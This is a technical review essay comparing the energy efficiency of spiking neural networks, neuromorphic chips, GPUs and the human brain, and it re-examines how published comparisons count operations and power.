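That result is useful only if the task needs the extra expressivity. If the conventional network can do the task without it, switching to the spiking one multiplies the energy by 14. The bounds are also theoretical maxima. Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the regions in small, randomly initialised networks and found that the number grew much faster with width in the conventional networks than in the spiking ones, even where the upper bounds were equal.

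### The defenders' reply

Supporters of spiking networks argue that better design could make them much sparser. *Sparsity-Aware Hardware-Software Co-Design of Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) proposes designing the network and the event-driven chip together, and suggests that such systems might need even fewer spikes than the brain because digital circuits are more reliable than neurons. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) adds that only a fraction of real neurons represent values by how often they fire, and the others use sparser codes. For example, a neuron can convey a value of any size by the timing of its first spike, so it needs only one. Yan and colleagues' twins don't cover such codes, and Ottati and colleagues found that these codes were still less accurate than counting spikes.

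*Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (2020), a survey, concluded that spiking networks did better than conventional ones on data from event-driven sensors and worse on ordinary images. It cautioned that comparing them means converting data from one form to the other, which biases the result. An event camera's output already consists of sparse signals spread over time, so the time steps are part of the task rather than added overhead. The eightfold advantage at equal accuracy in Lemaire and colleagues' model fits this argument.

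Yan and colleagues' model already accounts for the low energy of memory reads on neuromorphic chips, which place memory beside the arithmetic units. It assumes that every weight and voltage is stored in the core that uses it. The spiking network must still spend energy sending spikes between cores. For a typical network with four time steps and a firing rate of 0.1, the spiking version can use as little as half the energy of its non-spiking counterpart if spikes rarely leave their core. The advantage disappears once a spike makes an average of 0.46 hops between cores, or 0.67 if the chip can fetch each weight once and reuse it across time steps. The two published averages that Yan and colleagues cite are 0.64 and 1.5 hops.

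Some accelerators do the arithmetic inside the memory itself. According to *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023), both these accelerators and conventional grids of arithmetic units handle the sparsity of spikes poorly, particularly when fetching data. Placing memory close to the arithmetic can therefore lose some of the energy saving from silent neurons.

Castagnetti and colleagues reduce the number of time steps instead. Their neurons send multi-level spikes, which carry a number from 0 to *N*, so a neuron can convey *N* × *T* + 1 values in *T* steps. One step with four levels can replace four steps of ordinary spikes. On image classification, this cut the modelled energy to between a third and a half of an ordinary spiking network's, and a third of a conventional network's.

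Ottati and colleagues note that a spiking network with only one time step is equivalent to a conventional network with very low-precision numbers. The threefold saving comes from the model of Lemaire and colleagues, which counts energy for every zero in the conventional network. It doesn't show that multi-level spikes would use less energy than a low-precision conventional network that skips zeros. The result also depends on how much energy a spike with a value of 3 uses. *SpikeAD* distinguishes designs whose energy use rises with the average spike value from its own, whose energy use depends only on how often neurons fire.

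### Measured energy

The case for spiking networks is weaker in published results from real chips than in the models. Ottati and colleagues collected figures for several chips that classify ImageNet photographs, three of which were made on the same 28-nanometre process. Dividing each chip's power by the number of images it classifies per second gives the energy per image.

| Type of chip | Network | Accuracy | Power (mW) | Images per second | Energy per image (mJ) |
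|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | ResNet50 | 76.9% | 132 | 120 | 1.1 |
| Spiking | ResNet18 | 66.8% | 478 | 245 | 2.0 |
| Both kinds of circuit | ResNet50 | 77.1% | 34 | 123 | 0.28 |

The spiking chip used 1.8 times as much energy per image as the conventional one and was less accurate, although its network had only half as many weights. The chip with both kinds of circuit used a quarter of the conventional chip's energy at about the same accuracy. This supports Ottati and colleagues' suggestion that a mixture may work best, but the chips differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving is due to spikes. They found spiking and conventional chips about equally efficient on tasks with sequences of inputs. They had no comparable results for event-camera tasks, because the leading chips and models weren't addressing them.

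Lemaire and colleagues review other hardware comparisons, which have conflicting results. In one, small spiking networks on Loihi used less energy than their conventional equivalents on ordinary processors, but larger spiking networks for image recognition used more. The results of such comparisons depend on the chip as much as on the network.

More recently, Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash (2025), in *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks*, converted versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, into spiking networks. Using 4.6 picojoules per multiply-accumulate and 0.9 per accumulate, they claim energy savings of 65 to 85 percent for attention, the step that relates the words in a text to one another. But in their own table of estimates, the spiking version uses 13 to 35 percent more energy than the conventional one at 16 bits.

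They also ran both versions on Graphcore processors, which they considered well suited to spiking networks because their many threads can handle irregular work independently. The spiking version drew more power in all six settings with a reported figure. It was sometimes faster, though, so power divided by throughput is the fairer measure. Its energy use for the same amount of text ranged from 2 percent less than the other version's to 2.7 times as much. These processors aren't event-driven, so the test doesn't show how the network would perform on a neuromorphic chip.

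## Comparing energy per operation in brains, GPUs and neuromorphic chips

Much of the interest in spiking hardware comes from the brain's efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) draws hundreds. The two do different amounts of work each second, so the usual measure is energy per operation, which is power divided by operations per second. The result depends on what counts as an operation and how much of the power is included.

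### The brain's energy per synaptic event

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second gives 2 to 0.02 picojoules per event, or 0.2 picojoules at 1e14 events per second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) makes the same calculation with an average of 0.7 spikes per second and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or 0.29 to 0.029 picojoules per operation.

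Measurements of glucose consumption provide a partly independent check. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the primate cortex's energy use by its synapse density, which gives 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per synapse per second. At 2.8 million joules per mole, that is 0.023 to 0.042 picojoules per synapse per second. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, each synaptic event uses between 0.02 and 0.4 picojoules. Lennie's glucose rate for the human cortex corresponds to 8.9 watts. Divided by 5.3e13 events per second, that is 0.17 picojoules per event, which is within the same range.

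Energy per operation makes a system look more efficient if it does more operations on the same energy, whether or not the task needs them. A brain that did the same tasks on the same power with a tenth as many spikes would look less efficient, because it would use ten times as much energy per spike.

### A GPU's energy per operation

Nvidia lists the H100 SXM's maximum power as 700 watts. Dividing that by the chip's dense peak rates gives its lowest possible energy per operation at full power. The table also includes the newer Rubin, with an assumed power of 2,000 watts. If the true power is different, Rubin's energy figures change in proportion.

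| Format | H100, per operation (pJ) | H100, per MAC (pJ) | Rubin, per operation (pJ) | Rubin, per MAC (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, vector | 10 | 21 | 15 | 31 |
| 16-bit, tensor | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 8-bit, tensor | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 4-bit, tensor | Not supported | Not supported | 0.057 | 0.11 |

Sparse ratings would halve the H100's tensor figures without any change in the energy its circuits use.

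These figures are best cases, whereas 20 watts is what a working brain consumes. In the earlier estimate, an H100 serving a language model performed about 63 trillion useful operations per second. If the chip drew its full 700 watts, each operation used 11 picojoules, about 16 times the 16-bit figure in the table. An event-driven model of the brain would run on the vector units and use 21 picojoules per addition, not counting the energy used while waiting for memory.

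Olin-Ammentorp compares the brain with 170 AI accelerators from a survey. Most perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, his lower estimate for the brain, but some that use 4- or 8-bit integers come close to or exceed it. On current trends, he expects a digital multiplication to use no more energy than a synaptic event within about a decade.

The operation counts in this comparison probably differ by a factor of two, because manufacturers usually count a MAC as two operations, while Olin-Ammentorp counts a synaptic event as one and likens it to a multiplication. If an event corresponds to a MAC, the brain's range in the manufacturers' unit is 7 to 70 trillion operations per joule. The H100, at 2.8 trillion for dense 8-bit arithmetic, falls below the brain's lower limit under either count, but chips rated between 3.5 and 7 trillion exceed it only if a synaptic event counts as one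 operation.

### How the unit changes the ranking

The next table compares the same hardware using different units. The brain has 1e14 synaptic events per second on 20 watts. The H100 runs at its dense peak on 700 watts, using 8-bit tensor arithmetic in every row except the top one.

| What one operation is | Brain (pJ) | H100 (pJ) | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit MAC, one per synaptic event | 0.2 | 21 | Brain, by a factor of 100 |
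| An 8-bit MAC, one per event | 0.2 | 0.71 | Brain, by 3.5 |
| An 8-bit operation, one per event | 0.2 | 0.35 | Brain, by 1.8 |
| An 8-bit operation, ten per event | 0.02 | 0.35 | Brain, by 18 |
| An 8-bit MAC, one per synapse per millisecond | 0.0002 | 0.71 | Brain, by 3,500 |
| One bit of weight width (5 bits against 8) | 0.04 | 0.089 | Brain, by 2.2 |
| A bit-operation, product rule (5 × 1 against 8 × 8) | 0.04 | 0.011 | H100, by 3.6 |

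The H100 is ahead in the last row because the product rule counts all 8 bits of its activations, while a spike needs only 1 bit. The extra bits are useful only if the model needs graded activations rather than just spikes.

Uncertainty about the brain's event rate can also reverse the ranking. At 1e13 events per second, the brain uses 2 picojoules per event, and the H100 uses about a third as much per 8-bit MAC. At 1e15 events per second, the brain uses a thirty-fifth as much energy per event as the H100 uses per MAC. A Rubin doing 4-bit MACs would use less energy per operation than the brain's middle figure but more than its lowest. A claim about whether GPUs have overtaken the brain in energy per operation therefore means little unless it specifies the event rate and number format.

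### What neuromorphic chips count

Makers of spiking chips usually quote energy per synaptic operation (SOP), the closest machine counterpart of a synaptic event. Researchers multiply this figure by a network's SOP count to estimate the network's energy use, as *Hyperdimensional Decoding of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) does with TrueNorth's 26 picojoules per SOP. The energies below, except Hala Point's, come from a comparison in *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026).

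| System | What the rating counts | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, first generation | A SOP that software carries out on general-purpose cores | 11,300 pJ |
| TrueNorth (IBM) | A SOP at a 1-bit synapse | 26 pJ |
| Loihi (Intel) | A SOP with a weight of 1 to 9 bits | 23.6 pJ |
| Darwin3 | A SOP with a weight of 1 to 16 bits | 5.47 pJ |
| Tianjic | A SOP with an 8-bit weight | 1.54 pJ |
| SPINIC, a superconducting design | A SOP with a weight of 4 to 5 bits, before cooling | 0.00321 pJ |
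| Hala Point (Intel) | A SOP with an 8-bit weight, at peak rate and maximum power | 6.8 pJ |
| Hala Point (Intel) | An 8-bit operation, including skipped ones | 0.07 pJ |

Every system here except SPINIC uses more energy per SOP than the middle of the brain's range, 0.2 picojoules per event. Most also use more than the H100 does for an 8-bit MAC, and TrueNorth uses 37 times as much. The H100 is made with a newer process, and its peak figure assumes that each weight is reused for many calculations after it is fetched. TrueNorth's advantage is that it skips silent inputs. If only one input in 100 is active, the H100 uses 71 picojoules to do the dense calculation's 100 MACs, while TrueNorth uses 26 picojoules to do one SOP. The two chips use equal energy when about one input in 37 is active.

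Intel's two ratings of its Hala Point system imply energies per operation that differ about a hundredfold. The system, announced in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel rates it at 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, which gives the 6.8 picojoules in the table. For conventional networks, Intel rates it at up to 20,000 trillion operations per second and more than 15 trillion operations per joule. Intel measured that efficiency on a network in which about a tenth of the weights were nonzero and a tenth of the neurons were active, so roughly one operation in 100 took place. Each of those used about 6.7 picojoules, nearly the same as a synaptic operation in the first rating.

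The synaptic operation is the wrong unit for some machines. SpiNNaker2 has both ordinary processor cores and circuits for MACs, so its energy per operation depends on which of them a program uses. IBM's NorthPole keeps all its weights beside its arithmetic units and does MACs on 8-, 4- and 2-bit numbers instead of using spikes. IBM mainly reports how many images it classifies per joule.

Researchers often estimate Loihi 2's energy per operation using a figure from other hardware. *TONUS* (2025) assigns each accumulate 0.38 picojoules, the energy of an addition in a 7-nanometre processor, but cautions that a proper estimate would include more than arithmetic. *NEXUS* (2026) uses 23.6 picojoules, the figure for the older Loihi. Their energy estimates for the same work on the same chip therefore differ by a factor of 62.

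*NEXUS* builds 32-bit arithmetic out of spiking neurons and claims to use 27 to 168,000 times less energy than a GPU. Its comparison lists 0.040 nanojoules for a 32-bit addition that involves 1,674 spikes. At 23.6 picojoules each, those spikes use 39.5 nanojoules, about a thousand times the listed figure. The GPU's addition uses 1.30 nanojoules, so the spiking version uses about 30 times as much energy as the GPU, rather than 33 times less as claimed. The error is also visible in the list itself, which gives 0.153 nanojoules for a one-bit adder, more than for the 32-bit addition. The GPU's figure also includes memory access, while the figure for the Loihi neuromorphic chip covers only synaptic operations.

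#### From the core to the whole system

A SOP figure for the core leaves out the rest of the chip. *SINRL* (2025), on robot navigation, uses a formula with one more term:

Energy = SOPs × energy per SOP + neuron updates × energy per update

Intel's 2018 figures for Loihi put the energy of a neuron update at 52 picojoules if the neuron is inactive and 81 if it is active. Suppose the chip updates every neuron once per millisecond, and each neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second. A neuron then gets one spike per update on average, so each synaptic operation (SOP) effectively uses at least 23.6 picojoules for the operation itself plus 52 for the update, or about 76 in total. At 0.1 spikes per second, there are ten updates for each spike, and the total rises to about 540. At brain-like firing rates, most of the energy would therefore go to updating inactive neurons.

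TrueNorth's energy per SOP also depends on network activity. The superconducting paper's comparison lists both 26 picojoules per SOP and 400 billion SOPs per joule, but the second figure equals only 2.5 picojoules per SOP. IBM had reported about 46 billion SOPs per joule on a typical network and 400 billion on one with high firing rates and many active synapses. A busier network spreads the chip's constant power over more SOPs, so it uses less energy per SOP even though the chip draws more power in total.

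Cooling has an even larger effect on SPINIC, whose circuits only work at very low temperatures. Its headline figure of 3.21 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per SOP corresponds to about 311,000 billion SOPs per joule, close to the paper's estimate without layout and wiring. Including those lowers the efficiency to about 93,000 billion. The paper then multiplies the energy by 300 for cooling, a deliberately pessimistic allowance, and gets 311 billion SOPs per joule, or 3.2 picojoules per SOP, a thousand times the headline figure. Tianjic uses 2.1 picojoules per SOP with an ordinary data-centre overhead of 1.37. A more efficient version of the superconducting circuits would use only about 0.11 picojoules after the same cooling allowance, so the technology could still use less energy than Tianjic.

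### Computation and communication in the cortex

The brain's 20 watts is also a whole-system figure. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy by function. They counted combining inputs in the receiving cell as computation, and its energy is what the cell uses to pump back out the ions that enter at excitatory synapses. Long-distance communication is sending the result to other cells. An earlier draft, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for communication.

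The split between computation and communication depends on how the energy is counted. In the first version of their paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that computation used 0.2 watts and communication just over 20 times as much. Chopra's popular explainer, *Your brain runs on a light bulb*, draws on older energy budgets and says that most of the energy for a spike is spent after it reaches the synapses. However, he includes transmitter recycling in that share, which arguably belongs to communication.

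With Lennie's 5.3e13 events per second, 0.1 watts is 0.0019 picojoules per event, about a ninetieth of the 0.17 for the whole cortex. Anyone who quotes the smaller figure has to make the same cut on the chip. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory can take some 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. For an 8-bit MAC, Jouppi and colleagues' 7-nanometre figures give 0.077 picojoules for the arithmetic alone, compared with 0.71 for the whole H100 at its peak. (The H100's own process is newer, so its arithmetic probably uses somewhat less.)

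| | Whole H100 (0.71 pJ) | Arithmetic only (0.077 pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex (0.17 pJ) | Brain lower by 4 | Chip lower by 2 |
| Cortical computation only (0.0019 pJ) | Brain lower by 370 | Brain lower by 40 |

Only the top-left and bottom-right entries treat the brain and the machine alike. The other two can favor either one, and they are easy to produce by accident because the most commonly quoted energy figures are for arithmetic circuits and whole brains.

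Excluding communication energy from both the brain and GPU figures still gives an imperfect comparison, because it removes one of the brain's main advantages. A GPU spends much of its communication energy fetching weights, whereas a synapse stores its weight where the calculation happens, so the brain has to move only spikes. Whole-system figures are better for estimating the energy needed to run a whole model.

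The choice of what to count matters still more when people compare the brain with physical limits. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 1e8 times the minimum possible energy per bit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the brain within a factor of 1.26 of the limit, by comparing 3 watts for computing and communication with a minimum of 2.37 watts. That minimum implies 8e20 bit erasures per second, or about 8 million for each synaptic event at 1e14 events per second. The paper treats each new stretch of a neuron's voltage waveform as erasing the old one. This gives a very high count compared with the roughly 5 bits in a synapse's strength, and the paper's result is so near the limit because of this count rather than a new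 measurement of power.

### The dispute over Cannell's argument

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing hardware, makes the best-known argument that the brain is close to the practical limit of efficiency. He counts each synaptic event as one analog multiplication, or at most a handful of operations, which gives 1e14 to 1e15 low-precision multiply-adds per second. A 2021 GPU could do about as many, but it used around 300 watts, while he assumes the brain uses 10. By this count, the brain is about 30 times as efficient as the GPU.

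Cannell's argument that evolution left little room for improvement starts with noise. An analog device represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and random errors make that count imprecise. He estimates that a synapse needs about 100,000 of these particles to match 8-bit precision, at roughly 0.1 electronvolts each (an electronvolt is 1.6e-19 joules). That is 10,000 electronvolts, or 0.0016 picojoules, per event. At 1e14 to 1e15 events per second, the synapses need roughly 0.1 to 1 watt, and he puts the minimum for the wiring at a similar level. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. Cannell cares about this because it bears on whether AI hardware could quickly become far more efficient than a brain.

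Cannell thinks GPUs are limited by memory rather than raw speed. He estimates that one GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network, and they could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, he puts the power needed at a megawatt in total, or a kilowatt per copy, which is 100 times the brain's power. The per-copy figure assumes there is work for all 1,000 copies, because running even one would require enough GPUs to hold the whole network.

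Critics in the discussion of the essay objected to equating a synapse's operation with a multiply-add. A programmer can give a chip any two numbers in its format and get the correct product, at the advertised rate, in whatever order the program needs. A synapse receives only the inputs it is wired to, applies a weight the programmer can't set, and produces a noisy result. A multiply-add may describe the synapse well over some range of inputs, but the synapse still can't be used for other multiply-adds. Another commenter said the method amounts to asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain. Perhaps many neurons could be removed without any loss of ability, just as engineers can often prune artificial networks.

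Cannell's strongest answer is that the same complaint applies to chips. Much of what a GPU multiplies is zero or close to it, and a badly designed network might waste nearly all of its arithmetic, yet people still rate the chip by the operations it performs. He argues that this kind of waste is a matter of software. He adds that GPUs are less flexible than they look. They have so little memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic that they reach full speed only when multiplying one matrix by another. Their circuits are also fixed, whereas a brain can rewire itself and change the precision of its synapses.

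The critics' best response is that anyone can test a GPU's peak rate by running a suitable matrix multiplication and checking that it gets near the rating. There is no equivalent test for synapses, because nobody can make a brain multiply by an arbitrary matrix at 1e14 products a second. This seems right to me about useful computing per joule, but it doesn't undermine Cannell's count for the narrower question of how much energy different hardware needs to run a network like the brain's.

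A separate criticism of the physical limit, made in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, is that nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally requires erasing at most 16 bits, at about 0.02 electronvolts each, so the minimum is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. The post adds that moving a bit along a wire has no minimum energy. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which dissipate the energy of each bit they erase and each signal they send, and accepted that he should state that qualification more consistently.

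An 8-bit multiplication on real 7-nanometre hardware uses 0.07 picojoules, or about 440,000 electronvolts, which is some 70 times Cannell's analog figure and more than a million times the digital minimum. For the brain, the comparison again depends on how its energy is divided. At 0.2 picojoules, an event uses 1.2 million electronvolts, about 200 times Cannell's 6,000. If only Levy and Calvert's computational share is counted, it uses about 12,000, or twice his figure. Cannell's claim therefore looks strong for the synapse as a calculating device and weaker for the brain as a whole, unless his estimate for the wiring also holds. Commenters disputed that estimate, partly because ordinary network cables appear to use less energy per bit over a given distance than his model allows.

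### Energy per completed task

Measuring the energy used for a completed task avoids the question of what a synapse computes. Olin-Ammentorp does this for language. People speak at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. For machines, he took the measured energy per token of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs from ML.Energy, a public benchmark, and assumed two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than the brain did.

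That result depends on serving many users at once, or batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

Energy per token ≈ (*mb* + *k*)/*b*

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy for loading the weights and *m* is the extra energy for each request. Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights on one H100. Reading them all takes about a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second. At 700 watts, that is 15 joules per token or 29 per word, nearly five times the human figure. If 100 users shared each reading of the weights and the power stayed the same, the energy would fall to about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure. (This leaves out the memory each user's text needs, which would limit the batch.) A brain can't batch, but it also doesn't need 100 simultaneous conversations to be efficient.

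The human figure depends just as much on which power is counted. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's group in which a brain doing active tasks used only 5 percent more energy than a resting one. Counting only that extra power, about 1 watt, lowers the figure for speech to 0.3 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp prefers the full 20 watts because a brain can't switch off its other work. Counting the whole body's power, about 100 watts, gives 30 joules per word. For machines, the matching choices are whether to subtract the power of an idle chip and whether to include the server and its cooling.

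Training also takes energy. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person living for 25 years at 100 watts uses about 22 megawatt-hours, as much as training a model with 10 billion parameters. A company can copy the trained model onto any number of chips and spread that energy across all its users, while each person has to learn separately.

Standard benchmarks settle some of these choices in advance. MLPerf Power, from the industry group MLCommons, measures the electricity a system uses to perform a set task to a required accuracy. NeuroBench counts operations, but it also has a track that reports the measured speed and energy of complete hardware systems on shared tasks. These system measurements don't depend on how a SOP or a skipped multiplication is counted, so a spiking chip and a GPU can be compared on the same terms.

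IBM reported in 2023 that its NorthPole chip processed 25 times as many images per joule as a V100 GPU, which is made with a similar process, when running ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards at 28,356 tokens per second, using 672 watts. That is 0.024 joules per token, or about 0.05 joules per word, less than a hundredth of the human figure. The 672 watts covers the cards but not the server that holds them, and a model that small can't do most of what a person does with language.

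## Checking a published comparison of brain and machine

Most published comparisons of a brain with a machine give only some of the details needed to check them. A reader can usually recover the rest from the factors behind each figure:

1. Find the native unit of each figure, before anyone relabelled it as FLOP/s.
2. Identify the event that was counted, such as a spike arriving at a synapse or a bit read from memory.
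3. Note the precision on each side.
4. Check whether either side gets credit for skipped work, through a sparse chip rating or a clock-driven count of the brain.
5. Check whether each figure is a peak or an achieved rate. Neurons that all fire as fast as they can are the brain's equivalent of a chip's peak.
6. Find out what each power figure includes.
7. Redo the arithmetic with both sides on the same terms, and see whether the conclusion changes.

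### A brain rating from stored information

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that the human brain can do up to 6.24e18 FLOP/s in double precision (64 bits). That is more than twice the theoretical peak of the supercomputer El Capitan. In their model, small groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes, so the native unit is a bit of storage. This formula converts storage to arithmetic:

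FLOP/s = *I* / (3 × *μ* × *T*)

Here *I* is the stored information in bits, *μ* is the width of each number in bits and *T* is the time a pattern takes to repeat. The 3 is there because an operation reads two numbers and writes one. Ma and Guo estimate the brain's storage at about 7.5e18 bytes, or 6e19 bits. With 64-bit numbers and a *T* of 50 milliseconds, 6e19 / (3 × 64 × 0.05) = 6.25e18, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

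The formula measures how fast the brain could move data if it went through its whole memory every 50 milliseconds. The model brain moves 1.2e21 bits per second whatever the word size, so dividing those bits into shorter words raises the result, to 1.25e19 FLOP/s at 32 bits and 5e19 at 8 bits.

Ma and Guo equate the brain with 78,000 of the latest GPUs, which works out to about 80 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. They list 82.5 trillion for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, but that is its 32-bit rate, while their brain figure is in 64-bit operations. The card's 64-bit rate is a sixty-fourth of its 32-bit rate, so matching the brain figure would take about 4.8 million cards. If both were measured at 32 bits, it would take about 150,000. The mismatch understates the brain's relative computing power on their own assumptions, so correcting it would strengthen their conclusion.

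The storage figure has a much larger effect. It assumes that neurons can distinguish moments one Planck time apart (5.4e-44 seconds, often taken as the shortest meaningful interval), which gives each timing about 138 bits of precision. At a resolution of ten microseconds, roughly the finest difference the owl's auditory system detects, each timing would carry about 11 bits. The figure also assumes that the groups of neurons are nested in four layers. Without the nesting, Ma and Guo's conservative estimate is 8.24e15 bytes, which the same formula converts to 6.9e15 FLOP/s, about 1/400 of El Capitan's peak.

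The cycle time is also uncertain. One of the simulated groups repeated its pattern every 288 milliseconds, and using that value instead of 50 would reduce the headline figure to 1.1e18.

Their other method, based on spikes, multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, which gives 8.6e16 to 1.72e18 FLOP/s. Those firing rates are the fastest possible given the pause a neuron needs after each spike. At the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that the energy evidence supports, the same method gives 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s.

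Ma and Guo support their estimate with Landauer's principle. They allow 128 bit erasures per operation, which gives the 2.37-watt minimum discussed in the previous section, or 79 percent of the 3 watts they assign to computing and communication. Halving the word width would double the operations and halve the bits in each, leaving the minimum unchanged, so the check can't support the choice of double precision. It also gives only an upper limit on the estimate, and the conservative storage figure falls further below that limit, with a minimum of less than 3 milliwatts. When they compare the brain's FLOP/s per watt with a chip's, they use 20 watts, and 2.37 watts is 12 percent of that.

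Ma and Guo apply the formula correctly, and the choice of 64 bits matters little. The claim that a brain outperforms the largest supercomputers depends on the Planck time, the nested structure and the short cycle. Ma and Guo describe their figures as maximums and acknowledge that their model is poorly suited to floating-point operations and that the brain needs a different measure from FLOPS.

### A brain among chips of different precisions

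*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) lists the energy efficiency of machines from 2012 to 2025 in trillions of operations per second per watt, with the brain at the top at 40,000. Liang gets the brain's figure by dividing an estimated 1e18 operations per second by 25 watts, which is equivalent to 516 kilocalories a day. Liang doesn't state a precision for the brain's operations, while the machines' operations range from 64 bits to 1 bit.

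The table below regroups the machines by precision and shows the most efficient one in each group. The last column gives the number of operations per second a 25-watt brain would need to perform to match that machine's efficiency.

| Precision | Most efficient machine | Trillion operations per second per watt | Brain's lead at 1e18 | Brain speed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | El Capitan | 0.093 | 430,000 times | 2.3e12 |
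| 32-bit | Nvidia M40 | 0.028 | 1.4 million times | 7e11 |
| 16-bit | Nvidia B100 | 2.5 | 16,000 times | 6.3e13 |
| 8-bit | Nvidia B100 | 5 | 8,000 times | 1.3e14 |
| 6-bit | A research chip that computes in memory | 30 | 1,300 times | 7.5e14 |
| 4-bit | Nvidia B100 | 10 | 4,000 times | 2.5e14 |
| 1-bit | BinarEye, a research chip | 250 | 160 times | 6.3e15 |
| 1 to 8 bits | A research chip that computes in memory | 1,286 | 31 times | 3.2e16 |

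The brain stays first in every group, so mixing the precisions doesn't explain its lead. The lead comes from the figure of 1e18 per second, which matches a clock-driven count of 1e15 synapses at one-millisecond steps. With an event-driven count of 1e14 per second, the brain's efficiency falls from 40,000 to 4. That would still put it ahead of every 16-bit entry, but behind the B100 at 8 and 4 bits and all the research chips in the table above. Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 would put the brain at 40, ahead of every commercial chip but behind the two most efficient research chips.

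Some rankings among the machines do change when they are compared at the same precision. Nvidia's H100 looks better than Google's TPUv4 if a reader compares the H100's 8-bit entry (2.9) with the TPUv4's only entry (1.6), which is for 16 bits. The H100's 16-bit entry is 1.4, which puts it behind the TPUv4.

Holding the bit width constant also shrinks the trend over time. Liang credits 16-bit arithmetic with a roughly hundredfold gain in efficiency per GPU from 2012 to 2025, but the 2012 figure is a 32-bit rate. The earliest 16-bit GPU entry, from 2016, is 0.071, so the gain at constant width is about 35-fold over a shorter period.

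The table mixes dense and sparse ratings. It gives 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for one H100 but 32,000 trillion for a DGX-H100, a server with eight of them. Eight dense H100s would reach only 16,000 trillion, so the server's figure must be a sparse rating. This makes the server appear more efficient than the chip, at 3.1 against 2.9, even though its power also covers processors, fans and networking. Its dense efficiency is about 1.6. The entry for the older DGX-A100 has the same problem.

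The supercomputer figures are theoretical peaks, although Liang explains the choice of 64 bits by citing the Linpack test. Using El Capitan's Linpack score instead would lower its efficiency from 0.093 to 0.059. All the 64-bit entries are whole supercomputers, while most entries with fewer bits are single chips, so the gap between the two groups is not due to precision alone.

Liang labels the number format of every entry except the brain and plots a GPU's formats separately. He also warns that real utilization can fall well below the rated peak, and that 4-bit gains count only if accuracy remains acceptable. His conclusion that machines have much room to improve may still be right, but the size of the gap comes almost entirely from the brain's entry, which has no number format.

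### Brain-equivalents for a whole civilisation

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation uses about 1e16 watts, roughly the energy that reaches a planet from its star, while humanity uses about 2e13. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine computation each level could support:

Brain-equivalents = (share of power used for computing × total power × operations per joule) / operations per second of one brain

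Sharma uses 1e12 FLOP per joule for machines and 1e16 FLOP/s for a brain. He says the brain figure counts synaptic events as floating-point operations and adjusts for the large share of the brain's energy that goes to communication, citing Levy and Calvert. It isn't clear how that adjustment works, because an energy share doesn't indicate the number of operations. Reaching 1e16 FLOP/s from at most 1e15 synaptic events per second requires at least 10 FLOPs per event.

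Several of his results don't depend on this step, because the brain figure either isn't used or cancels out. Moving from today's power to Type I multiplies the available computation by 500, whatever figure is used for the brain. Using all of humanity's energy for computing would give 2e25 FLOP/s, compared with the 1.8e21 to 1.1e22 FLOP/s that he estimates AI used in 2024, so his point that current use is far below what the energy supply allows still holds.

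His results on how much computation each person could have depend completely on it. The next table shows the share of its energy that a civilisation of 10 billion people would need to use for computing to give each person one brain-equivalent, at 1e12 FLOP per joule.

| FLOP/s of one brain | Share of today's energy | Share of Type I energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1e15 | 50% | 0.1% |
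| 1e16 (Sharma's central value) | 500% | 1% |
| 1e17 | 5,000% | 10% |

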